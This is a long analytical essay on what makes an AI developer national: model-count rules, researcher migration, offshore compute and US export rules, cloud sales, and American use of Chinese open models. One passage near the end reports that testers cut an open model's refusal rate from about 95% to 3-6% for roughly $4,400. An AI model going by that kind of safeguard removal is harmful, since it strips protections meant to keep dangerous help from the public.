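A 2021 law gives British ministers powers over takeovers in sensitive industries, but it came too late for the sale of DeepMind. The government has obtained other benefits by asking for them, including through a deal in December 2025 that Google could presumably have declined. The deal gave British scientists priority access to DeepMind's AI technologies, City AM reports.

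### Which country gets the credit for a model

Anyone ranking countries by their AI models has to decide whether DeepMind's work is British or American. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong with one each. According to a footnote, a model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it is affiliated with an institution based there. A model whose authors come from institutions in two countries can therefore count once for each.

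Suppose developers release ten models in a year. A San Francisco company makes five. A London laboratory with a Californian parent makes three on its own and two jointly with its parent's staff in California.

| Rule | United States | Britain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Location of authors' institutions, counted in full for each country | 7 | 5 | 12 |
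| Location of authors' institutions, shared equally | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Counting a model in full for each of its countries produces twelve national credits for ten models. Dror Poleg avoids this in a chart of the computing power used for training by dividing each multi-country model equally between its countries. But equal shares are arbitrary too, because a model with 95 authors in California and five in London would count as half British.

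The authors' "institution" is also ambiguous when a laboratory has a foreign parent. In its count of models by organisation, Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's work under Google, which has 12 models for 2025. Britain's total is one, so at most one of the 12 counted as British. If all 12 had, Britain would have ranked third in the world, well ahead of South Korea. The United States would still have led China, by 38 models to 30, even if all 12 had been taken from its total.

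Stanford HAI takes its data from Epoch AI, a research group that records the countries associated with each AI developer and has a "Multinational" label for those associated with several. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) also uses Epoch's data and lists "Multinational" separately from the countries. The separate entry describes companies like Google DeepMind more accurately, but people who consult a national ranking usually want to know which country is ahead.

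### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory, helped to build the Chinese AI industry. Microsoft (1998) announced it in Beijing in front of Chinese officials and the leaders of prominent research institutes. It was Microsoft's second research laboratory abroad, and the company planned to spend about $80 million on it over six years.

Former staff of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory include senior leaders at DeepSeek and at SenseTime, an early Chinese AI company, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*. Another is Wang Zhongyuan, the head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who also worked at Facebook (Washington Times, 2025). The well-funded laboratory probably mattered a good deal, because chances to do leading AI research in China were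 quite limited even five or ten years ago, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) point out in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Some of these people would surely have done well without Microsoft.

From China's point of view, Microsoft's laboratory there looks like a real example of Robert Reich's Corporation B, a foreign-owned company that does its valuable work locally. China continued to benefit after people left Microsoft.

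Microsoft's AI laboratory in Beijing has become harder to maintain. American export controls limit which chips and AI models Microsoft's engineers in China can use, so for this purpose the US government treats an American company's employees much like foreign customers. Microsoft's president told American lawmakers in 2023 that the company did no research in China on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies. The Abacus' *Microsoft won't shut down the Beijing AI Lab* describes the laboratory as Microsoft's largest outside the United States, with hundreds of researchers. Microsoft considered closing it but decided to keep it and move some of the best people out.

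Some staff went to a new laboratory in Vancouver. TechNode (2023) reported that it would remain part of the Beijing-based organisation. Microsoft Research Asia has since opened laboratories in Tokyo and Singapore. At the Singapore launch in July 2025, the president of Microsoft Research called Microsoft Research Asia a bridge between "East and West" (Techgoondu (2025)). In a job advertisement that November, Microsoft Research still listed Beijing and Shanghai among its major sites.

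In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China jobs in the United States and three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. Some might have left anyway, but Microsoft had made the offers to keep its expertise in the company, and part of that expertise went to its Chinese competitors.

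Microsoft says it remains committed to China, although it made only 1.5% of its revenue there in 2024. According to Reuters's sources, it stayed partly to keep access to Chinese engineers.

### Where the researchers come from

Most data on the origins of AI researchers come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. In 2020 the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China, published a Global AI Talent Tracker based on the 2019 conference. Its researchers picked 175 papers at random and looked up where all 675 authors had studied and worked. They used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to their origin. They repeated the exercise for 2022, and The Economist applied the method to 600 papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

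| Year of conference | First degree from China, all authors | First degree from China, authors at American institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 27% |
| 2022 | Nearly half | 38% |
| 2025 | About half | About 35% |

The 2022 figure for American institutions comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. In 2025, authors at American institutions were as likely to have a first degree from China as from the United States. These authors include university staff, and The Economist warns that the conference may give a distorted picture. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while more and more of the best American researchers work for secretive companies that publish little.

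Figures for individual companies are scarcer and vary widely. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list includes marketing and design staff, who probably lower the share. When Meta set up its "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, all of its first 11 announced hires were immigrants and seven had been born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Meta's figures cover only a handful of very expensive recruits. Neither group is a good guide to the typical researcher at an American developer, and a degree from a Chinese institution does not show someone's current citizenship.

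#### Staying and returning

Most Chinese researchers who came to the United States have stayed. The New York Times cited a Georgetown University study in which nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 remained for at least five years. Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether this was still true after relations between the two countries worsened. In 2025 they looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies.

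Sheehan and Zhuang also assigned nationalities to employers, using the location of their headquarters. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as working for an American institution, and one who moved there from Seattle would count as having stayed. This probably affects few of the 100, but it means that some of the 87 who still work for American institutions may no longer live in America.

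Other figures suggest that more younger researchers now stay in China or return there. According to The Economist, 68% of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees had remained in China, compared with about a third in 2019. Among those with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28%. These numbers are compatible with the 87% because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already established in America in 2019, whereas The Economist's sample includes people who had only just finished their studies or had never left China. Stanford HAI, using data that exclude researchers in China, also finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the last year of its data alone, though more still arrived than left.

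DeepSeek, for example, needed few returnees. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China. That last figure is weak evidence of a large return flow, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to live in China. To learn how many emigrants go home, researchers have to start with a sample of emigrants, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

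### From a multinational workforce to a multinational company

American developers employ many foreign researchers, but this alone does not make them multinational, just as a London hospital with many Filipino nurses is still a British hospital. Foreign staff make a company less national only if they change how it behaves, where its knowledge goes or which governments have power over it.

Researchers seldom decide how a company behaves towards governments, whether or not they are citizens of its home country. Google kept its Pentagon contract despite objections from hundreds of its employees. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, argued against Google's position inside the company for months and then resigned. Google's American employees could not stop the contract, so employing only Americans would not have made the company's policy any more or less American.

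Knowledge also tends to collect at headquarters, as the Office of Technology Assessment found in the 1990s. OpenAI, with about 30 researchers in London, still seems to fit that pattern. DeepMind was the major exception while its London managers controlled Gemini. The move to California makes DeepMind look more like the companies in the old studies.

Defenders of the multinational view can reply that nobody can confine researchers' knowledge to one country. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, whose open models many American start-ups now use. Johnston and Zegart count 80 DeepSeek authors who have worked or studied in the United States. This group is the most cited in the sample, and most of its members are now in China, with methods they learned in America.

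These careers are strong evidence that AI knowledge is multinational, but weaker evidence that the companies are. Moonshot's founder studied in Pittsburgh and former Microsoft employees run Chinese laboratories, but neither fact made Moonshot American or Microsoft less so. If anything, these careers show how easily people can use knowledge gained at a company of one nationality to build a company of another.

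The threat to leave could give foreign staff more influence than their formal powers do. One engineer told Nolan that Google has paid large bonuses to keep researchers. Several prominent people in London left anyway, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were paying more, Google had fallen behind, and shares in a company that had not yet listed might make them rich. Those motives give an employer reason to offer more money and better computing power, but not to take more account of Britain.

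Turner resigned over policy, and researchers who share his objections could move to Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for the Pentagon. Jumper and two of his AlphaFold colleagues also went there. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic's London office may have the same commute and will still work for an American company.

Foreign offices more clearly affect which governments a developer must worry about. An American company with 60 researchers in London has to follow British employment law there, but it could move or replace them. Larkfield has 600 of its 1,000 staff in London and Bengaluru. The American pause on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied even to the company's own foreign employees. A similar order to Larkfield could stop most of its staff from working on its best model. Larkfield would therefore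 have a much stronger reason than OpenAI to fight the order or move its headquarters.

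## Computing power located abroad

A developer can train a model in a country where it has no researchers. Larkfield has two thirds of its compute in Norway, but all its staff are in San Francisco, London and Bengaluru. Some Chinese developers have gone abroad for compute because American law keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China.

### How a developer rents chips

Three businesses usually take part. One owns the building and supplies power and cooling. Another, the cloud operator, buys the chips, often with borrowed money, and keeps them running. The developer pays to use the chips for a fixed period and sends its code and training data over the internet.

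Aolani is a neocloud, a cloud operator that specialises in AI chips. In October 2026 it signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts of capacity in Malaysian data centres, where it would install and run the chips, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

When training ends, the operator still has the chips, but the developer keeps the model and can easily move it home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in less than half an hour.

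The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that American export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore pay to use one in another country.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

By 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, which cites two people with direct knowledge who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made specially for China. The companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese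 operators. Neither company responded to requests for comment.

The British neocloud Nscale's filings for an American share listing give firmer evidence that a Chinese company rented computing power abroad, though not that it trained models there. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's customer Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, used the chips in a Norwegian data centre. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The filings did not mention ByteDance, so an investor who checked only the customer's name and address would have thought it was a Singaporean company.

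Chinese developers may not take private data out of China, so if a Chinese client wants a model customised with its own records, the developer has to train it in China. DeepSeek trained its models in China with Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans, and worked with Huawei engineers on Chinese replacements.

### The Malaysian cluster

The Norwegian site is small compared with a plan that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* says ByteDance was working with Aolani on a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, in 500 systems of 72 chips each. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had previously had about $100 million of hardware, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026).

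Aolani may not have installed the whole cluster. In September it announced 22,000 more chips for Malaysia and the Philippines, which would bring its total to just over 48,000 (Aolani, 2026). Without those, it would have about 26,000, well short of the 36,000 planned for ByteDance's cluster. Part of the cluster may still have been on order, or the plan may have shrunk.

Whose computing power is it? Four sensible ways of asking give four answers.

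| Question | Answer | Power that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Malaysia | To refuse permits, cut off electricity or seize the machines |
| Who supplied them? | Nvidia, under American export law | To withhold more chips |
| Who owns them? | Aolani | To choose the customers, within its contracts |
| Who uses them? | ByteDance | To decide what to train, and to keep the result |

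Malaysia used some of its power in July 2025, when it began to require permits for moving high-performance American chips out of the country. American officials had suspected smugglers of sending them on to China. But Malaysia has no claim on the models that ByteDance trains there, and Malaysian companies do not get to use the chips just because the chips are in the country.

TechRepublic calls Aolani a Malaysian operator, but Aolani says it was founded in Singapore, where it has its headquarters. Its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, and its founding investors include K3 Ventures, a Singaporean venture capital firm. Aolani's nationality is of limited importance, however, because the company cannot use chips that it has leased out. Aolani stresses that customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them. This is a good answer to the charge that it sold chips to a Chinese company,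 but the customers still train models on them.

ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide. It has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. An engineer in Seattle could therefore start a training run in Malaysia, on chips owned by a company in Singapore, for an employer in Beijing.

### From buying to renting

Nvidia did not object to the Malaysian plan. A spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the export rules allowed companies to build and run clouds outside controlled countries "by design". Buying the chips would have been different, because under guidance BIS issued on 31 May 2026, companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world needed a licence to receive advanced chips.

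That requirement dated from November 2023. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), the guidance settled whether it still applied. This had been in doubt because the Biden administration had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger set of regulations that the Trump administration then declined to enforce. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls, but lawyers saw the guidance mostly as a clarification, as Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary could not buy chips for a building in Malaysia without a license, but it could still rent them from Aolani.

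The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers renting. It has two main parts.

The first rule concerns the customer and requires a licence for chips going to data centres that give a "significant" amount of compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country. Officials will decide each application on its merits, so the rule is not a complete ban.

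"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A B200 can do about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

2,250 × 16 = 36,000.

The limit is then 12,000,000 / 36,000, or about 333 chips. Five of the 500 systems in the Malaysian plan would together exceed it, and the whole cluster would be more than 100 times the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to the total for data centres that are linked to work as one, so operators cannot easily avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

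The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant number to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Centres that already served such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions".

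The second part, which concerns the destination, is the licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports.

| Chips go to | Who will use them | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
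| Norway | Larkfield | No |
| Norway | ByteDance, to train a language model | Yes, because of the user |
| Norway | ByteDance, only to recommend videos | No |
| Malaysia | Malaysian companies, through Aolani | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysia | An American company, in its own data centre | No, with reports |
| Malaysia | ByteDance, through an American company | Yes, because of the user |

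The third row reflects an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS does not think these systems pose the same security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose best-known products choose videos for people to watch.

For the first part of the rule, a developer's nationality depends on where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. ByteDance's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands and global institutions own most of its shares, but neither fact exempts the company, and neither does the location of its engineers or of the chips. Ownership matters only indirectly, because data centres must check whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control their customers. This approach resembles the nerve centre test in *Hertz*, except that a subsidiary also takes its parent's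 nationality.

### Early effects

The rule affected lending almost at once. Loans to data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have exceeded $49 billion since 2023, and much of the business depended on Chinese customers, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026). CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a short Chinese financial news item, reports that banks asked extra questions about a $480 million loan to Aolani and that a $6.6 billion loan was delayed for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Citi and JPMorgan had already added terms on American chip exports to a loan for Bridge, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026).

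Lenders increasingly want proof of an American export licence before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). A Malaysian data centre operator willing to risk trouble with Washington still cannot buy many chips if its bank refuses to take that risk.

Chinese developers are changing their plans too. Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion but said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

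These reports from the first few weeks are about loans and budgets and do not show how much compute Chinese developers will lose. That depends on how many licences BIS grants, how many operators ignore the deadline, and how well Chinese chips work for training. In 2025 most Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips for training and used Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

Alibaba also has its own data centres in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) reports that Alibaba opened its sixth there in November and is counting on replacements for foreign AI chips. If Alibaba filled such a site with chips it designed itself, the site would still be in Malaysia, but its owner, user and chip designer would all be Chinese. The US government would then have much less power over the site than it has over Aolani's.

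### American developers in the Gulf

American developers also use compute abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan, G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. The cluster is part of a larger campus that G42 is still building, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

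Foreign companies will do much of the computing in Abu Dhabi, as in Malaysia. But the chips in Abu Dhabi and their main user will both be American, so the US government has reasons to keep that cluster supplied that don't apply to ByteDance's.

The Emirati government could still do a good deal of damage in a dispute. It could seize the chips and the building, much as Barcelona Traction lost its Spanish business. It could cut off the electricity or the network connection in minutes, without any technical skill. Or it could leave everything running in exchange for concessions, such as a share of the capacity for its own agencies or access to data on the machines.

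How much OpenAI would lose depends on what it was using the site for. If it was training a model, it would lose the work done since it last saved a copy elsewhere. If it was running a finished model for customers, the model would be on the machines. Copying the file would take no more than half an hour, and anyone who managed it could use the model elsewhere. Encryption makes that harder, but people with physical control of the machines would have time to look for a way round it.

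Losing computing capacity could matter more to a company than losing a file stored abroad. If Norway switched off Larkfield's data centre there, Larkfield would still have its models and staff, but only the third of its computing power that is in Texas. A training run that would have taken three months on all its chips would take about nine, if speed is proportional to the number of chips. Competitors could release several models in that time.

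A seizure would also harm the host country. Chips wear out and become outdated, and the Emirates would have trouble getting replacements from the United States. Washington has already used this dependence as leverage. In 2024 it made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. According to The Decoder, G42 had to sell them to keep buying from Nvidia and to receive the $1.5 billion that Microsoft planned to invest.

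The November rule leaves this power in place. Morrison Foerster notes that it restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The exemption for American companies applies to the five newly added countries. An American developer may therefore need a licence for chips in Abu Dhabi that it would not need for the same chips in Malaysia, even though BIS added Malaysia to the list because of the risk of diversion.

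ByteDance's position in Malaysia is weaker than OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi. Both companies depend on a host government, but OpenAI's home government controls the supply of chips. China's government can stop ByteDance from using a foreign cluster, for example by tightening its rules on data, but it cannot make Nvidia or Aolani keep the cluster running.

### National soil or national companies

One view is that a country's AI capability consists of the compute on its own soil. The best argument for this view is that, in an emergency, a government can protect, requisition or keep supplying electricity to a data centre on its own territory, whoever owns it, but can do none of these things abroad. This is partly why Amodei opposed large training centres in the Gulf.

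On the other view, a country's capability is the computing power its companies can use, wherever it is located. A model that ByteDance trains in Malaysia is as good as the same model trained in Beijing. Counting chips by location would have underestimated what Chinese developers could do in 2025, and would have credited Norway with 2,000 chips that ByteDance was using.

The November rule is a problem for this second view. ByteDance's foreign compute had looked like Chinese capability, but an American agency then made it depend on a licence. Companies can lose access to rented compute on ninety days' notice, however large and useful it is, so the amount they can use today is a poor guide to what they could use in a serious dispute.

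But the first view does not deal well with disputes either, because it leaves out the supply of chips. France could stop anyone from removing Mistral's processors near Paris, but it could not replace them with French ones. If Malaysia seized Aolani's cluster, it would have tens of thousands of excellent chips, but few people with experience of training a frontier model on them and little prospect of buying more. Compute at home is much more secure if the country can also make the chips, or at least has a supplier that will not cut it off. Chinese developers that move their budgets to Chinese chips are buying that security, probably with some loss of performance.

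Which count to use depends on the period. It makes sense to include chips rented abroad when predicting what models a country's developers will release in the next few months. An estimate of what they could train after two years of hostility should leave out most of those chips and account for how the chips at home would be replaced.

Neither count should include models that already exist. If BIS refuses a licence for the Malaysian cluster in February, ByteDance may lose access to the chips, but it will keep every model it has trained on them.

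## Foreign customers and cloud distribution

A developer can sell a finished model in countries where it has no staff, machines or shareholders. Under the customer test, a company belongs to the country whose people and businesses supply most of its revenue. Larkfield has no nationality by this test because no single country supplies most of its revenue. Europe, its largest market, supplies 45%.

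### Revenue and use by country

Anthropic is American by the customer test. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (东方财富网, 2026), a short Chinese news item on its draft prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts total 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, so foreign customers paid roughly $1.5 billion. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the 2025 total, and the split may have changed.

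Use is far more international than revenue. Anthropic said in September 2025 that almost 80% of consumer use of Claude, its family of models, was outside the United States. The company's revenue was still mostly American. Many consumers pay nothing, and subscriptions supplied less than 20% of revenue that year. Most of the rest came from customers, mainly businesses, that pay according to how much they use the models.

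Even revenue is hard to assign to countries. If a software company in San Francisco pays for Claude, builds a coding tool on it and sells the tool to German programmers, Anthropic's sale is American although the tool's users are German. A few large buyers can also shift the totals. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters's reading of the draft prospectus. If Anthropic assigns revenue by billing address and one of these customers is American, moving that customer's billing address to London would raise Anthropic's foreign share from about 33% to 45%, although the same people would be using Claude for the same work.

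Some foreign users also hide where they are. The chairmen of two US House committees write that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, which they could use to train their own.

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, depends on foreign customers much more than Anthropic does. According to its prospectus, more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. Judged by where its customers are, MiniMax is less Chinese than Anthropic is American. American chip rules still treat it as Chinese because its headquarters are in China.

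### Selling through a cloud company

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres in many countries, grouped into regions. In the usual arrangement, an AI developer lets the cloud company install its model in some of these regions. A business that already rents storage or computing power there can switch the model on from its account, and the cloud company adds the cost to its bill. The developer gets customers abroad without opening an office or a data centre near them.

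Anthropic made 11% of its revenue through cloud companies in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The cloud companies keep about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales. Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and lists the cloud company's part as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If Anthropic left that part out of its revenue, the 2025 share would be about 43%.

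These figures include American customers, so they can't be used to work out how much of the foreign business goes through cloud platforms. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud sales were about $2.2 billion and its direct sales about $2.4 billion. Either channel could have accounted for all $1.5 billion of foreign revenue.

Anthropic sets the price and contracts directly with customers who buy through a cloud company. The cloud company bills them and collects the money, rather than simply buying the model and reselling it. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. Amazon and Google can also see Anthropic's prices and terms, although they sell competing models of their own.

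Suppose a Portuguese engineering firm uses Larkfield's model through Amazon's cloud and chooses to run it in Amazon's data centres in Spain. Under Amazon's standard contract, European cloud customers deal with a subsidiary in Luxembourg, under Luxembourg law. The firm also accepts Larkfield's own terms. If the firm's files contain personal data, European data protection law applies to them. Spanish officials can inspect or close the data centres. The US government can give orders to Amazon's parent company in Seattle and to Larkfield's managers in San Francisco.

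The firm now depends on both Amazon, which could close its account, and Larkfield, which could withdraw the model. Either could act without the other's consent. Both answer to the US government, so an American developer that sells through Amazon does not expose its customers to a second home government. A European developer that sells through Microsoft adds the US government to its home government, which is why the sales channel matters so much to Mistral's claim of independence.

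### American products built on Chinese models

Chinese models reach American companies mainly as downloads. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint investigation of this practice, using three companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives the details.

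Airbnb, the rental platform, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 messages and other interactions a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and put them to "non-trivial" use. It set the threshold for non-trivial use at $5,000 of computing and serving costs, which is very low for a company of its size, so the count is better evidence of widespread experimentation than of deep dependence.

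Anysphere makes the programming tool Cursor. It built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a model from Beijing-based Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the original. A customer who checked Anysphere's registration, owners and offices would have found an American company and no sign of the Chinese model.

Wider figures suggest that the three companies are not unusual. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year from the leading website for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy may process millions of queries and another may never run. Still, companies have obvious reasons to choose these models, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists low cost, easy customisation and good performance. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight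 model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The investigation was partly about whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen's 12 recommendations begin with an American programme to build open-weight models. They also want:

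- a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components inside each product;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, with narrow exceptions;
- a similar ban for high-risk functions in critical infrastructure;
- systematic government testing of Chinese models.

In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Under the chairmen's proposals, Airbnb could probably keep using Qwen for customer support, as long as it did not use the model in any federal work.

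### What a developer can do after the download

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer for these models and had no commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore has no contract to cancel. It also cannot read the messages or switch off Airbnb's copy, just as Mistral could not switch off a copy on the Danish agency's own servers.

A licence gives the developer some legal rights, and the chairmen note that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But to enforce a licence against an American company, a Chinese developer would first have to discover that the company was using its model, and would then probably have to sue in an American court. If Anysphere's customers could not tell what Composer 2 was based on, a developer in Beijing might also have trouble finding out.

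Users can even undo choices the developer made in training. Zhipu, the Beijing developer, trained its newest open model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model refused about 95% of them. Testers cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

The developer still controls the next version and can release it on worse terms or not at all. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A company that needs near-frontier models would be affected within months, but one that uses a model to summarise support calls might manage with its current version for years.

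### Do foreign customers make a company less national?

A company that earns much of its money abroad has reason to keep foreign customers happy, even when its own government wants something else. If foreign revenue loosens a company's ties to its home country, we should see such companies resist government orders that would reduce their foreign sales.

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft, which earns about half its revenue outside the United States, refused to hand them over. It warned that foreigners would stop trusting American technology companies if Washington could obtain data stored anywhere. The company lost at first but won on appeal in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed a law that requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever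 they store it. The prosecutors got a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

This mostly fits the prediction. However, Microsoft also sued the government in 2016 over secrecy orders that affected its American customers, so foreign sales cannot have been its only motive. It fought in court and never claimed a right to ignore a final ruling. It also supported the 2018 law, which let companies object to some orders that conflict with foreign law.

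Anthropic is a worse fit. It gave up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. Foreign customers supplied about a third of its revenue in 2025, but they lost access to two models in June 2026.

Larkfield's position suggests why companies go to court but seldom go further. Suppose the US government orders it to hand over a German customer's data, and the news would drive away a fifth of its European customers. Obeying would cost it 9% of its revenue (a fifth of 45%), enough to justify a large legal bill. But if it defied a court's final order, it could lose its San Francisco office and its supply of chips, and its executives could go to prison. Foreign customers affect what a company wants from its government much more than they affect whether it obeys.

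### Foreign sales as a source of state power

A rival view is that foreign sales make a company more useful to its home state. If a firm in Lisbon relies on a model that a company in San Francisco can switch off, the US government gains some power over that firm, and its power abroad grows with each new foreign customer. American officials who want allies to buy complete packages of American AI may see this as an advantage.

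The House chairmen accuse China of the same strategy. They cite an instruction from its State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote about "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that state investment funds and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers keep prices low despite heavy losses. The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread across rural America before Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

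The two views are compatible. Microsoft's foreign customers gave it a reason to fight the warrant, but prosecutors could seek emails stored in Dublin only because an American company had customers there.

The comparison with Huawei is right that Chinese models are hard to remove. Officials can find a radio on a mast, but a model that someone has renamed and built into another product is very hard to trace. That difficulty does not give Beijing control over the models. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. That would be expensive and inconvenient, but the old model would keep working in the meantime, whereas the Lisbon firm could lose Larkfield's model in an afternoon.

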